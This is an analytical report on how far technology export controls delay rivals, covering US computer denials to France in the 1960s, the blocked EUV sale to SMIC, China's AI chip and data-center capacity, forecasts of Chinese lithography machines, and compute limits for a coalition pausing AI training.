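Accounts of the 1987 panel's conclusions seem to conflict. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported that the controls had not significantly improved American security and had cost the United States 188,000 jobs and $9 billion a year. The panel's own summary, in the National Academies study, describes multilateral controls as an appropriate policy and the American efforts to strengthen them since the late 1970s as necessary. The two accounts are consistent if the panel objected mainly to rules that the United States imposed alone, and it did recommend easing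 American controls to match those of its NATO allies. A rule that only one supplier follows reduces that supplier's sales but does not delay the buyer much.

Neither conclusion includes an estimate of the delay in years, and the panel accepted that knowledge of the controls' effects on security "will never be complete." The 1988 committee thought the leaks that would matter most were of Western technology diverted directly into production, which would help the Soviet Union "tremendously" because the lag had become so large. Stolen production equipment can supply a whole industry, not just the one laboratory that a stolen computer would serve. The committee also warned the United States not to base its controls on the assumption that its lead was invincible.

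### Large computers for the French hydrogen bomb

The United States also denied computers to France, an ally. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) set a policy of opposing new national nuclear forces outside NATO's control, and France was building one. That same year, the American firms Control Data and IBM announced very large computers that the French Atomic Energy Commission wanted.

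Before refusing the sales, American officials considered whether doing so would delay the French program. In late 1964, Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant* that the issue was largely whether blocking the sales would inhibit the program enough to justify interfering with trade. He called the matter complex and gave no figure. He was more definite about a French request for 63 kilograms of enriched uranium, which he thought the United States should grant because a refusal would cause the French only minor technical inconvenience.

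Washington refused the computer license in May 1965, according to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013), though another French history puts the refusal a year later. In October 1966 the two governments agreed to let the civilian side of the French commission, but not its weapons division, buy large American computers. The civilian side acquired a Control Data 6600 a year later.

France first tested a hydrogen bomb on August 24, 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic test. Britain had taken less than five years and China less than three. The missing computer cannot account for the whole difference, because France had already spent more than five years on this step when it was refused the computer. The refusal could have delayed the test by at most three years and three months, the time between the two events.

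The history of the French bomb suggests that the true figure was much lower. Billaud, a physicist who directed France's weapons design center at Limeil from 1962 to 1966, blames the slow pace on the defense ministry's refusal to pay for hydrogen bomb research and on the lack of an idea for how to compress the fuel before heating it. His center already had a powerful American computer, an IBM Stretch. In June 1965 the head of its fusion branch asked for all the available computing time to write a new simulation program. Billaud thought the obstacle was conceptual and removed him.

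Billaud was defending his own decision, but his account also suggests that a faster computer might have helped. The breakthrough began when an engineer noticed an unexpected effect in a computer simulation, and colleagues worked out that radiation was compressing the material. Michel Carayol turned this into a workable design in April 1967. With a faster machine, the team might have run more simulations and noticed the effect sooner.

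An earlier computer could have brought Carayol's design forward by less than a year. The civilian Control Data machine arrived a year after the compromise. If the weapons division had received its license in May 1965 and waited as long, it would have had the computer in about May 1966, 11 months before Carayol's design. The computer might also have shortened the later design calculations, but it would not have prevented managers from leaving Carayol's proposal largely unused for five months. The evidence best fits a delay of between zero and one year.

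The ban continued into the 1970s, but the definition of a large computer changed. In 1971, according to Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, the United States stopped requiring special French assurances for machines that transferred less than 200 million bits a second. A fixed limit would have covered more and more ordinary computers as the technology improved.

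In 1975 the French ordered a still larger machine, the CDC 7600, for weapons design. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, reported that Henry Kissinger had promised sympathetic consideration, but export licensing officials still had orders to refuse. IBM was angry because the government had consistently told it that such sales were forbidden. Kissinger, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, recommended approval in 1976. He argued that France might make do by combining several weaker American computers it already owned. He said a refusal would not stop its nuclear program but "may slow that process somewhat," which is the closest these officials came to estimating the delay.

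### What SMIC might have done with EUV machines

China is the main current case. Its chipmakers depend on lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto silicon wafers. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, cost more than $100 million each and come only from the Dutch company ASML. The Dutch government blocked the sale of one to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC after the United States began pressing it to do so in 2018.

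SMIC has managed without EUV by using older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines more intensively. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) explains that in an immersion DUV machine, a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer sharpens the image. Chipmakers can then print one layer of a chip in several exposures, each adding part of the pattern, to get finer features than a single exposure allows. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the factory tends to produce fewer good chips.

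In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller describes what might have happened without the ban. SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. The Chinese government would have increased its investment, and SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC and ahead of Samsung and Intel. Western firms would have invested less because they expected lower profits. Chinese memory makers would also have advanced faster with better tools.

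The first step of this argument is the most secure, since SMIC had a particular machine on the way. Older types of chips provide some support for the step from one machine to rapid expansion. China could freely buy the tools to make them, and its firms expanded enough to discourage Western investment. Comparing older chips with advanced ones varies the export controls while holding the government and much of the industry constant. But older chips are easier to make, so success with them doesn't guarantee success with advanced ones.

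The weakest step in the argument is the last one, that SMIC would have reached second place. Samsung and Intel both had EUV machines and still fell behind TSMC, so buying the equipment is not enough. The result also depends on which controls the counterfactual removes. The United States restricted many other chipmaking tools in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands soon followed. If those later rules had still applied, SMIC might have had EUV machines but not enough of the other equipment it needed to use them.

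Chris Miller's counterfactual gives only SMIC's market rank, so estimating the delay also requires a figure for how far behind TSMC it would have been without the controls. TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025) reports his view that SMIC was five to six years behind TSMC, while the Central European Institute of Asian Studies put the gap for Chinese logic chips at three to five years in 2026. SMIC's lag just before the ban took effect is a useful baseline. It began making 14-nanometer chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC started its comparable process.

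| Assumed lag without controls | Delay if the lag is now 5 to 6 years | Delay if it is now 3 to 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years, as in 2019 | 1 to 2 years | 1 year gained to 1 year lost |
| 2 years, a close second | 3 to 4 years | 1 to 3 years |
| None, level with TSMC | 5 to 6 years | 3 to 5 years |

The middle row is closest to Chris Miller's account and implies a delay of one to four years. The top row assumes that SMIC would have stayed as far behind without the controls, so the controls have delayed it by at most two years. Neither row measures the effect on quantity. A factory that makes 7-nanometer chips in small numbers has reached the quality milestone but may still be years from making enough to supply a country.

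### China's chip output and data centers

Measuring quantity is also difficult. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that without well-defined measures of success, analysts measure whatever is easy to quantify. The usual unit for AI computing is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines it as a chip's peak number of operations per second divided by the H100's. Peak speed can overstate a chip's actual performance. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a peak speed close to the H100's, but researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it performed only 60% as well.

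*China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, December 2025) compares the total computing power of the AI chips Huawei and Nvidia produce, multiplying each company's output by the performance of its chips. McGuire assumed for the sake of argument that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, four times the American government's estimate. Even then, Huawei's total would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. With half as many Huawei chips, the share starts below 3% and falls to 1% by 2027. These are forecasts based on the two companies' published plans. McGuire was arguing for keeping the controls, but his generous assumptions about Huawei make the gap look smaller.

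A shortage of memory partly limits Huawei's output of AI chips. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. McGuire cites an estimate that Huawei could have had as many as 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, in 2025, but enough memory for only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. On this estimate, memory was on the critical path and the dies had slack, in the terms of the engineering studies, so more dies would not have raised Huawei's output that year.

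The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory rises from nearly three times to nine over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios implies that Huawei produces roughly 0.5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2028. McGuire expected Huawei's share to shrink over the next two years, while these figures have it doubling from a lower start, but both put it at about 1 or 2% by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would still produce about 11% of what Nvidia does.

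In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a better chip than any it had previously approved. McGuire estimates that if Nvidia sold three million in 2026, China would acquire more computing power that year than it could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Withholding the chips would therefore delay China from reaching that annual supply by at least two to three years. This estimate counts only legal supply, so smuggled chips and rented computing would make the real delay shorter.

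Chinese data centers are less far behind than one would expect from these production figures. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a directory entry updated on November 6, 2026, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. Its computers draw 170 megawatts, and the site cost $6.4 billion. Epoch AI projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Horinger is one of China's largest sites, but Epoch AI found that it had only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

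Horinger is about two years behind by the matching method, since the first Colossus, in Memphis, opened with 100,000 H100s in September 2024. The gap is this short, despite a capacity of 7%, because American data centers have grown very fast.

| What is matched | Chinese date | Leader's date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of a phone chip | 2023 | 2021 | 2 years |
| Phone chip made at 7 nanometers | 2023 | 2018 | 5 years |
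| AI chip better than Nvidia's H200 | Late 2027, planned | 2024 | Over 3 years |
| Data center on the scale of 100,000 H100s | By November 2026 | September 2024 | About 2 years |

The data center figure is weak evidence of how many such sites China could fill with chips. Horinger uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and McGuire suspects that TSMC in Taiwan made most or all of them for Huawei, in breach of the controls. If he is right, the two-year lag reflects leakage as much as Chinese manufacturing.

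### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

Chinese AI models are even closer to the leaders. Chris Miller wrote in July 2025 that American and Chinese models were fairly evenly matched on standard tests, and concluded that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in the quality of Chinese models. By late 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A lag depends on how fast the leader is moving as well as on the size of the gap:

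lag in years = log(leader's computing ÷ follower's computing) ÷ log(leader's yearly growth factor)

According to McGuire, the computing power needed to train a leading model has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power has as much as the leader had about 19 months earlier.

| Follower's computing as a share of the leader's | Lag in computing |
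|---|---|
| 50% | 6 months |
| 20% | 13 months |
| 7% | 22 months |
| 1% | 39 months |

If Chinese developers had relied only on Huawei's output, and if a model's quality depended only on computing, their models would be about three years behind, but they are much closer than that. National output is a poor guide to what one developer can use for a training run, because American companies divide their chips among many developers and use a large share to serve customers. A Chinese company can narrow the gap by putting its best chips in one place. Chips made abroad and ways of getting more out of each chip account for the rest of the difference between the three-year estimate and the actual gap.

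In 2024, China legally imported about a million chips that Nvidia had downgraded to comply with export controls, according to AI Frontiers. That is five times as many AI chips as the American commerce secretary expected Huawei to make in 2025. Chips bought before a rule tightens remain useful for years, so a new restriction takes time to have its full effect.

Chris Miller reports that a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained more than two million chips from TSMC before being shut down in 2024. McGuire puts the number at nearly three million dies. By either count, the shell company was a larger source than Huawei's domestic suppliers. Smugglers have also brought finished Nvidia chips into China, mostly in small shipments in the known cases.

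American rules stop Chinese companies from owning the best chips, but McGuire says they let those companies rent the same chips through cloud services. A Chinese developer can then train a model in a foreign data center and bring only the finished model home.

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with less computing power. When they publish their methods, a company that starts later can use them from the beginning and avoid repeating some of the leader's failed experiments. Chinese companies have also had a strong reason to find their own ways to use less computing power. DeepSeek's founder said the company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

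**Distillation** means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which is cheaper than discovering the same abilities from scratch. Chip controls do not prevent this, because the answers arrive over the internet. Distillation can shorten a lag to a few months, but it helps less with moving ahead, because it works best for abilities that a stronger model already has. How much of China's progress it explains is disputed.

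The controls may have delayed Chinese developers by more than their current short lag. McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity, and that chips are the only American advantage. If so, Chinese developers with unlimited chips might have taken the lead. If they are six months behind but would have been six months ahead without the controls, the delay is a year. If they would have been level, the delay is six months, and if the lag has some other cause, the controls could have caused no delay.

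Chip shortages may also limit how many people can use a model more than they limit its quality. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it had to restrict access, presumably because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. Yet media reports in the same period suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be idle. Chris Miller blames poor management by state-owned companies and suggests that the controls may have made this worse by signalling that AI chips were politically important to own. A national total would not show whether some companies lack the chips they need while others leave theirs idle.

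### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Like Goswami, critics of the controls expect the restrictions to build up China's own chip industry. According to CSIS, the Chinese government reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and two leading makers of chip equipment, AMEC and Naura, at the center of a new initiative in March 2023, five months after the United States tightened its rules. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips already running popular models and beginning to train them. The Trump administration decided to allow H200 sales partly out of worry about Huawei as a competitor.

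McGuire replies that Huawei is falling further behind. Under Huawei's published plans, its 2026 AI chips would have less processing power than the one it already sold. The best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025, and he expected the ratio to reach 17 by the second half of 2027. Chinese developers have also been reluctant to switch to Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

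The two sides are partly measuring different things. Self-reliance usually means the share of a country's chips that it makes itself, and that share rises when imports stop, even if domestic production doesn't grow. A country that makes 200,000 chips and imports a million makes 17% of the chips it uses. If the imports stop, it makes 100% of the chips it uses, but has only a sixth as many. Evidence that controls sped up domestic production has to show that factories made more chips, or better ones, than they would have with imports available.

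Timing also complicates the critics' case, because the Chinese government had been investing heavily in chipmaking since about the mid-2010s, before the controls of 2018. Some of the growth that followed would have happened anyway. But a government can spend for years without getting large customers to try domestic products, and the controls supplied those customers. They probably did help equipment makers such as Naura, since Chinese factories had less reason to buy Naura's machines while foreign ones were available.

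In an older example, France launched a national computer program, the Plan Calcul, in 1966, partly because the United States was refusing it the largest computers. Another cause was the American company General Electric's takeover of France's main computer maker, Bull, in 1964. Mounier-Kuhn notes that the plan aimed at medium-sized business computers and left its proposal for a very large one vague. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the program's archives, concludes that an attempt to build a commercial industry shrank to a program that the government funded, ran and bought from. By 1969 France had more large computers than any other country except the United States, but many were American. The embargo helped to start a domestic industry, though that industry did not supply the machine the weapons laboratory had wanted.

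China is a much larger market than France was and has sustained its spending for longer, so its program could succeed where the French one did not. If it does, it would matter which goods suppliers had withheld. Selling China finished chips reduces demand for Huawei's chips. Selling it EUV machines would have strengthened SMIC but reduced demand for Chinese lithography machines. In Chris Miller's counterfactual, China has many more advanced chips than it does today, but it makes them on Dutch machines that need Dutch parts and service.

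## Forecasts of when China can make its own lithography machines

Chinese chipmakers still depend on foreign lithography machines, although many of their other tools now come from Chinese firms. The memory-chip maker YMTC bought about half its equipment from American suppliers until it came under export controls in 2022. It is now moving towards factories built mostly with Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Lithography machines are much harder to replace. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, report that ASML has 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines and a monopoly in EUV machines, which each have more than 100,000 components. A factory can't print advanced chips without such machines, so China needs to make its own before it can have an independent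 supply of those chips.

Immersion DUV machines can make chips down to 7 nanometers, the most advanced that China now produces in quantity. Building its own would let China expand that production even if ASML stopped selling to it. Building EUV machines would let it make large numbers of better chips, at 5 nanometers and below.

### A forecast based on ASML's history

Low and colleagues published their forecast in June 2026 through a website called The Substrate and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI. They estimate when Chinese machines will enter large-scale commercial use, making 7-nanometer chips with immersion DUV or 5-nanometer chips with EUV. They do not count a machine that only prints a few working chips under controlled conditions.

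The forecast's reference class, or set of past cases, contains only ASML, whose history is used in two ways. The industry method measures how long the world's chip industry took to go from first work on a technology to commercial use, and adds that period to the date when China began. For example, the first DUV machine for research appeared in 1988, and TSMC began making 7-nanometer chips 30 years later, in 2018. China's main lithography firm, SMEE, started in 2002, so the same interval gives a forecast of 2032.

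The product method matches the best Chinese machine to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML took to advance from that machine to a more capable one. In 2025 SMIC was reportedly testing a 28-nanometer immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a firm linked to Huawei. Low and colleagues judge it similar to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML needed eight more years to produce a machine capable of 7 nanometers, and TSMC began commercial production at that level three years later. Adding these intervals to 2025 gives 2033 for a Chinese machine capable of 7 nanometers and 2036 for commercial production.

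| Chinese machines in large-scale use | Method | Earliest date | Latest date | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, 7 nanometers | Industry | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 | 2035 |
| Immersion DUV, 7 nanometers | Product | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 | 2034–35 |
| EUV, 5 nanometers | Industry | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 | 2041 |
| EUV, 5 nanometers | Product | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 | 2038 |

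The industry method's later DUV date counts from 2011, when SMEE first sold a machine with a krypton fluoride laser, an older kind of DUV. Its two EUV dates differ in whether they count China's effort from a government plan in 2015 or from Huawei's involvement in about 2021. From these results, Low and colleagues take the mid-2030s as the anchor for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. They think a forecast of either in the 2020s needs a strong justification.

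The product method is more convincing because it starts from a machine that someone has apparently built. One of the industry method's timelines starts in 2002, with an SMEE project that failed to produce a DUV machine. But the product method still depends on a guess about which old ASML machine a secret Chinese one resembles.

A forecast based on ASML's record also leaves out failures, as an average of completed weapons programs does. Canon and Nikon worked on EUV too, but neither turned it into a commercial product. ASML's intervals can suggest how long China will need if it succeeds, but not how likely it is to succeed.

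The DUV forecast may be too late because it relies on TSMC's dates. TSMC had to develop a 7-nanometer manufacturing process before it could use ASML's machines for 7-nanometer production, whereas SMIC already has such a process. A good enough Chinese machine could therefore go into use sooner after it became available, which favors 2033 over 2036.

### Can a follower with state backing go faster?

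The anchor dates assume that China will match ASML's pace. Low and colleagues discuss many reasons why China might be faster or slower, but do not use them to adjust the dates.

As followers, Chinese engineers can avoid some of ASML's mistakes. ASML tried liquid xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before switching to tin droplets, and Chinese engineers can start with tin. They can also take apart the ASML machines that Chinese factories already own, buy secondhand parts through intermediaries and hire people who have built the machines. Sources in the Chinese EUV project told Reuters that their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. Hackers from China have also broken into ASML several times.

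State money removes another obstacle. ASML's suppliers had to decide whether EUV would ever repay their investment, while Chinese suppliers know that the government wants the machines and will pay for them. The latest round of China's national chip fund is meant to invest $48 billion, partly in lithography. Low and colleagues add that increasingly capable AI could speed up software, simulation and perhaps experiments, though how much is a major uncertainty. AI has improved quickly since ASML developed EUV, which is a good reason to allow for dates well before the anchors.

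Other differences point to a slower schedule. ASML relied on suppliers such as Zeiss, which already led the world in optics, and worked closely with TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Chinese suppliers and chipmakers have less experience, and a single missing component can delay a whole machine. Chinese firms also make less than 1% of the light-sensitive chemicals China uses for the two main kinds of DUV lithography, and have barely begun research on the ones EUV needs.

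Chinese factories have also been reluctant to use Chinese machines. A lithography machine improves when its makers study how it performs on thousands of real wafers, but a factory loses output while it helps them do so. As long as SMIC can buy from ASML, it has little commercial reason to accept that loss. The government can pressure SMIC to accept it, and export controls give the company a commercial reason to do so by limiting what it can buy from ASML.

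These judgments can shift the forecast dates by several years. If China needed a third less time than ASML did, the product method would give about 2030 to 2032 for immersion DUV and 2033 to 2034 for EUV. If it needed a third more, the dates would be about 2036 to 2040 and 2041 to 2044. We can't tell from ASML's history which assumption is closer to the truth.

### What other forecasters expect

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret, state-backed Chinese project had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025. The machine could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. According to Reuters, the government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

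ASML's chief executive had said that China would need "many, many years" to develop such technology, and in 2024 suggested that China was 10 to 15 years behind. ASML knows the engineering better than anyone, but it also has a commercial interest in what people believe about China's progress. Governments may see less reason to let ASML sell more if they believe that export controls will not soon create a Chinese rival, but the same belief among investors makes ASML's shares worth more.

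TrendForce reports that in September 2026, analysts at the bank UBS expected high-volume production of Chinese immersion DUV machines within two to five years, but thought China unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. They compared China's abilities to ASML's in about 2004, some 15 years before ASML began mass-producing EUV machines. If China matched ASML's pace, it would mass-produce them in about 2041.

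| Forecast or target | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the EUV project | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines | By 2030 |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production of immersion DUV machines | 2028–31 |
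| UBS, September 2026 | EUV machines | Probably after 2036 |
| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | Large-scale production of 7-nanometer chips with immersion DUV | 2032–38 |
| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | Large-scale production of 5-nanometer chips with EUV | 2037–44 |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different milestones. ASML's EUV machines could be called pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019, so Patel could be right about 2030 even if commercial production came in the 2040s. Similarly, UBS could be right about immersion machines in 2028 without contradicting Low and colleagues, because ASML shipped its first immersion machine 11 years before the one capable of 7-nanometer production.

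The dates of 2030 and 2038 for EUV are also compatible, since a project can produce its first working chip long before it can supply a factory. But to reach large-scale commercial production by 2030, China would have to do in five years what took ASML 12 to 14. UBS's doubts about EUV within a decade only weakly support Low and colleagues' forecast, because UBS also measured China against ASML. If ASML's history is a poor guide, both forecasts could be wrong in the same direction.

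@lithos_graphein (2026), an anonymous engineer who reports 30 years of work in lithography, is more skeptical, and argues in *Lithography War* that even 2030 is too early for Chinese versions of the banned immersion machines. The main evidence is that Nikon cannot get its immersion machines into advanced factories, although the engineer considers them as good as ASML's. This suggests that a good machine may not find customers. But Nikon had to compete with ASML, and a Chinese manufacturer might not have to if export controls or its own government kept ASML out.

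### The DUV machines of July 2026

About five weeks after Low and colleagues published their forecast, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion DUV machines. The about five machines planned for 2026 would go to chipmakers including SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker CXMT.

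Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in August 2023 with $1 billion in registered capital, and it has since absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Reuters relied on one unnamed source, who said the machine was far from matching ASML's and would probably need more testing.

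The forecast concerned large-scale production of 7-nanometer chips, and the new machines fall short of that in three respects. Some press coverage still treated the first shipments as a refutation. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasted them with a forecast "barely a month old."

The Chinese machines are apparently 28-nanometer machines. Low and colleagues thought a machine of this kind might make chips below 28 nanometers, though many would be defective, but would still be some way from making 7-nanometer chips in volume. There are also few of them. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five machines a year with ASML's 130. Even with the 20 planned for 2027, China would have 25 of its own, about 7% of the roughly 350 advanced ASML machines that @lithos_graphein estimates are running there.

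The third shortfall is in sustained use. JP Morgan analysts quoted by Reuters pointed out that making a handful of machines is different from making machines that stay accurate, fast and reliable over thousands of wafers. A chipmaker has to run a new machine for some time to find out whether it can.

The July Reuters report described Aishengna's first deliveries as still to come. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines and that testing in chip factories had begun. As of early December 2026, neither Aishengna nor the three chipmakers appears to have confirmed the deliveries or published any results. In September, UBS, which knew of the July reports, still put high-volume production at least two years away.

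In November, SMEE said that more than 90% of the key components in its machines for printing wafers were Chinese and that the machines were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). A high share of local parts does not show that a machine is advanced. When China's science ministry ordered an SMEE machine in December 2025, rumors described it as a 28-nanometer model, but later reporting suggested that it used the older krypton fluoride laser.

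The July news justifies a small change to the forecast. Yuliangsheng had aimed for mass production in 2027, and Low and colleagues expected its 2027 machine to resemble one ASML introduced in 2009. If Aishengna reached that level in 2026, China is a year ahead of the schedule they assumed. The product method would then give 2032 to 2035 instead of 2033 to 2036. The change would be larger if SMIC soon used many of the machines for commercial chips, because its engineers and Aishengna's would learn faster.

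A group of Chinese academics and chip executives proposes a similar pace in a policy article on the next five-year plan. By 2030, they say, China should have a dependable all-Chinese production system at 28 nanometers, stable production at 14 and a trial line at 7. Low and colleagues think this would put large-scale 7-nanometer production in the early 2030s. The proposed timeline is probably optimistic, because the group wants the government to fund the work, but it is still later than some outsiders' forecasts.

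### An EUV light source with 15 watts

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a prototype EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the company claims to have sourced 90% of it in China. The light source is still three to five years from mass production, and its power and long-term stability are unsolved problems. It produces 15 watts, while ASML's commercial machines use sources of roughly 250 watts or more. A weak source makes each exposure take longer, so a machine can print far fewer wafers a day.

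If Langdao Silex meets its schedule, it will have a commercial light source between 2029 and 2031. Someone would still have to combine it with mirrors precise enough for EUV, suitable chemicals and a system for moving the wafers, and then make the machine reliable. ASML needed ten years to get from its first full EUV prototype to commercial 5-nanometer chips at TSMC. The light source is therefore weak evidence against a starting estimate of the late 2030s, though it suggests that China is developing its own parts to replace the foreign ones in the 2025 prototype.

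In Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, two South Korean materials scientists suggested other reasons for the publicity. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks such announcements may be meant partly to persuade the United States that its controls are futile. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points to pressure on state-backed projects to show results and attract money. Ahn says China also announced a DUV machine a few years ago, and he has not heard of anyone using it in mass production. In April, in The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), Ahn accepted that China could demonstrate a single EUV machine but doubted that it could build one for high-volume manufacturing within ten years.

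Secrecy can hide a project's progress as well as its failures, and it misled American analysts in this way when they forecast China's first weapons-grade uranium. Similarly, outsiders did not learn of the EUV prototype until months after it was completed.

### From a date to a delay

The Dutch government blocked the sale of an EUV machine to SMIC in 2019. If Chinese EUV machines make their first chips in 2030, that will be 11 years after the blocked sale. If large-scale production begins in 2038, that will be 19 years after the blocked sale.

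Both figures are upper limits on the delay, because SMIC would have needed time to start using the Dutch machine. ASML shipped its first EUV machine for high-volume production in 2017, and Samsung and TSMC began using such machines commercially two years later, in 2019. At that pace, SMIC would have started in 2021. A slower start is more likely, since SMIC was about four years behind TSMC in 2019. TSMC began making 5-nanometer chips with EUV in 2020, so SMIC would have followed in 2024 if the gap had stayed the same.

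| Chips from Chinese EUV machines | Years after the blocked sale | Delay if SMIC had started in 2021 | Delay if SMIC had started in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working chips, 2028 (government target) | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| First working chips, 2030 (people close to the project) | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Large-scale production, 2038 (product method) | 19 | 17 | 14 |
| Large-scale production, 2041 (industry method) | 22 | 20 | 17 |

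The rows for 2028 and 2030 compare the date of a first working chip with the date of commercial production at SMIC, so they understate the delay to commercial production. The forecasts imply that this delay is roughly 14 to 20 years. That is longer than any delay the nuclear cases support attributing to denial, but it is mostly a prediction. By the end of 2026, SMIC had lost at most five years of commercial EUV production if it would have started in 2021 without the controls, or two years if it would have started in 2024.

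The calculation also assumes that the controls last and that China gets no EUV machine from abroad. If ASML were allowed to sell EUV machines to China in 2029, for example, SMIC might be making chips with them by 2031, regardless of Chinese toolmakers' progress.

These are delays in making chips with EUV, not in building EUV machines, which the blocked sale may have brought forward.

### Why China loses fewer usable chips

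China can make some advanced chips without EUV machines, so a delay of 14 or more years in producing those machines does not delay its advanced chips by as long. TSMC made its first 7-nanometer chips with immersion DUV machines, so SMIC did not need EUV to do the same. SMIC was four years behind in 2019, and its 7-nanometer phone chip of 2023 came only about a year later than it would have if that lag had held.

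Below 7 nanometers, export controls mainly make China's chips more expensive and reduce how many it can produce. SMIC has tried to make 5-nanometer chips with DUV machines by exposing each layer several times. TrendForce (2025) cites estimates that SMIC's wafers could cost up to 50% more than TSMC's, with as few as 33% of the chips working. Suppose a 100-chip wafer costs TSMC $10,000 and 80 of the chips work, so each working chip costs $125. If SMIC's wafer costs $15,000 and 33 chips work, each working chip costs about $455, more than three and a half times as much.

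A government that badly wants the chips can pay that price to avoid part of the delay. Money does less to raise the quantity of chips, because SMIC needs more DUV machines to make the same number of working chips and for now depends on ASML for them. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and under the current rules it can still buy an immersion model capable of making 7-nanometer chips.

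The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would end those sales. The Senate's version would also stop ASML from servicing its machines already in China. @lithos_graphein argues that this would backfire, because Aishengna could then maintain the abandoned machines, copy their parts and collect the operating data that ASML uses to improve its designs. On this view, continued sales and service would delay Chinese machines more than a ban, because they keep Chinese factories as ASML customers.

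The argument is plausible for the design of future machines, because Chinese toolmakers most lack experience in working factories. But Chinese engineers can already take apart machines their country owns, so a ban would not give them new access to the hardware. Chinese chipmakers would lose ASML's spare parts and engineers immediately, while better Chinese machines would take years to arrive. A ban could therefore reduce China's output of 7-nanometer chips in the near term, even if it ended China's need for ASML sooner.

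## Using delay figures to plan a chip-based pause

A coalition that pauses AI training needs to know how long it has before a holdout can run a training job above the agreed limit. That time is the delay caused by denying the holdout chips plus the time the holdout would have needed without the denial. With a two-year delay, the coalition has three years if the holdout was one year from the limit, and twelve if it was ten years away.

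Proposals usually set the limit as a number of arithmetic operations, which inspectors can estimate from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶.

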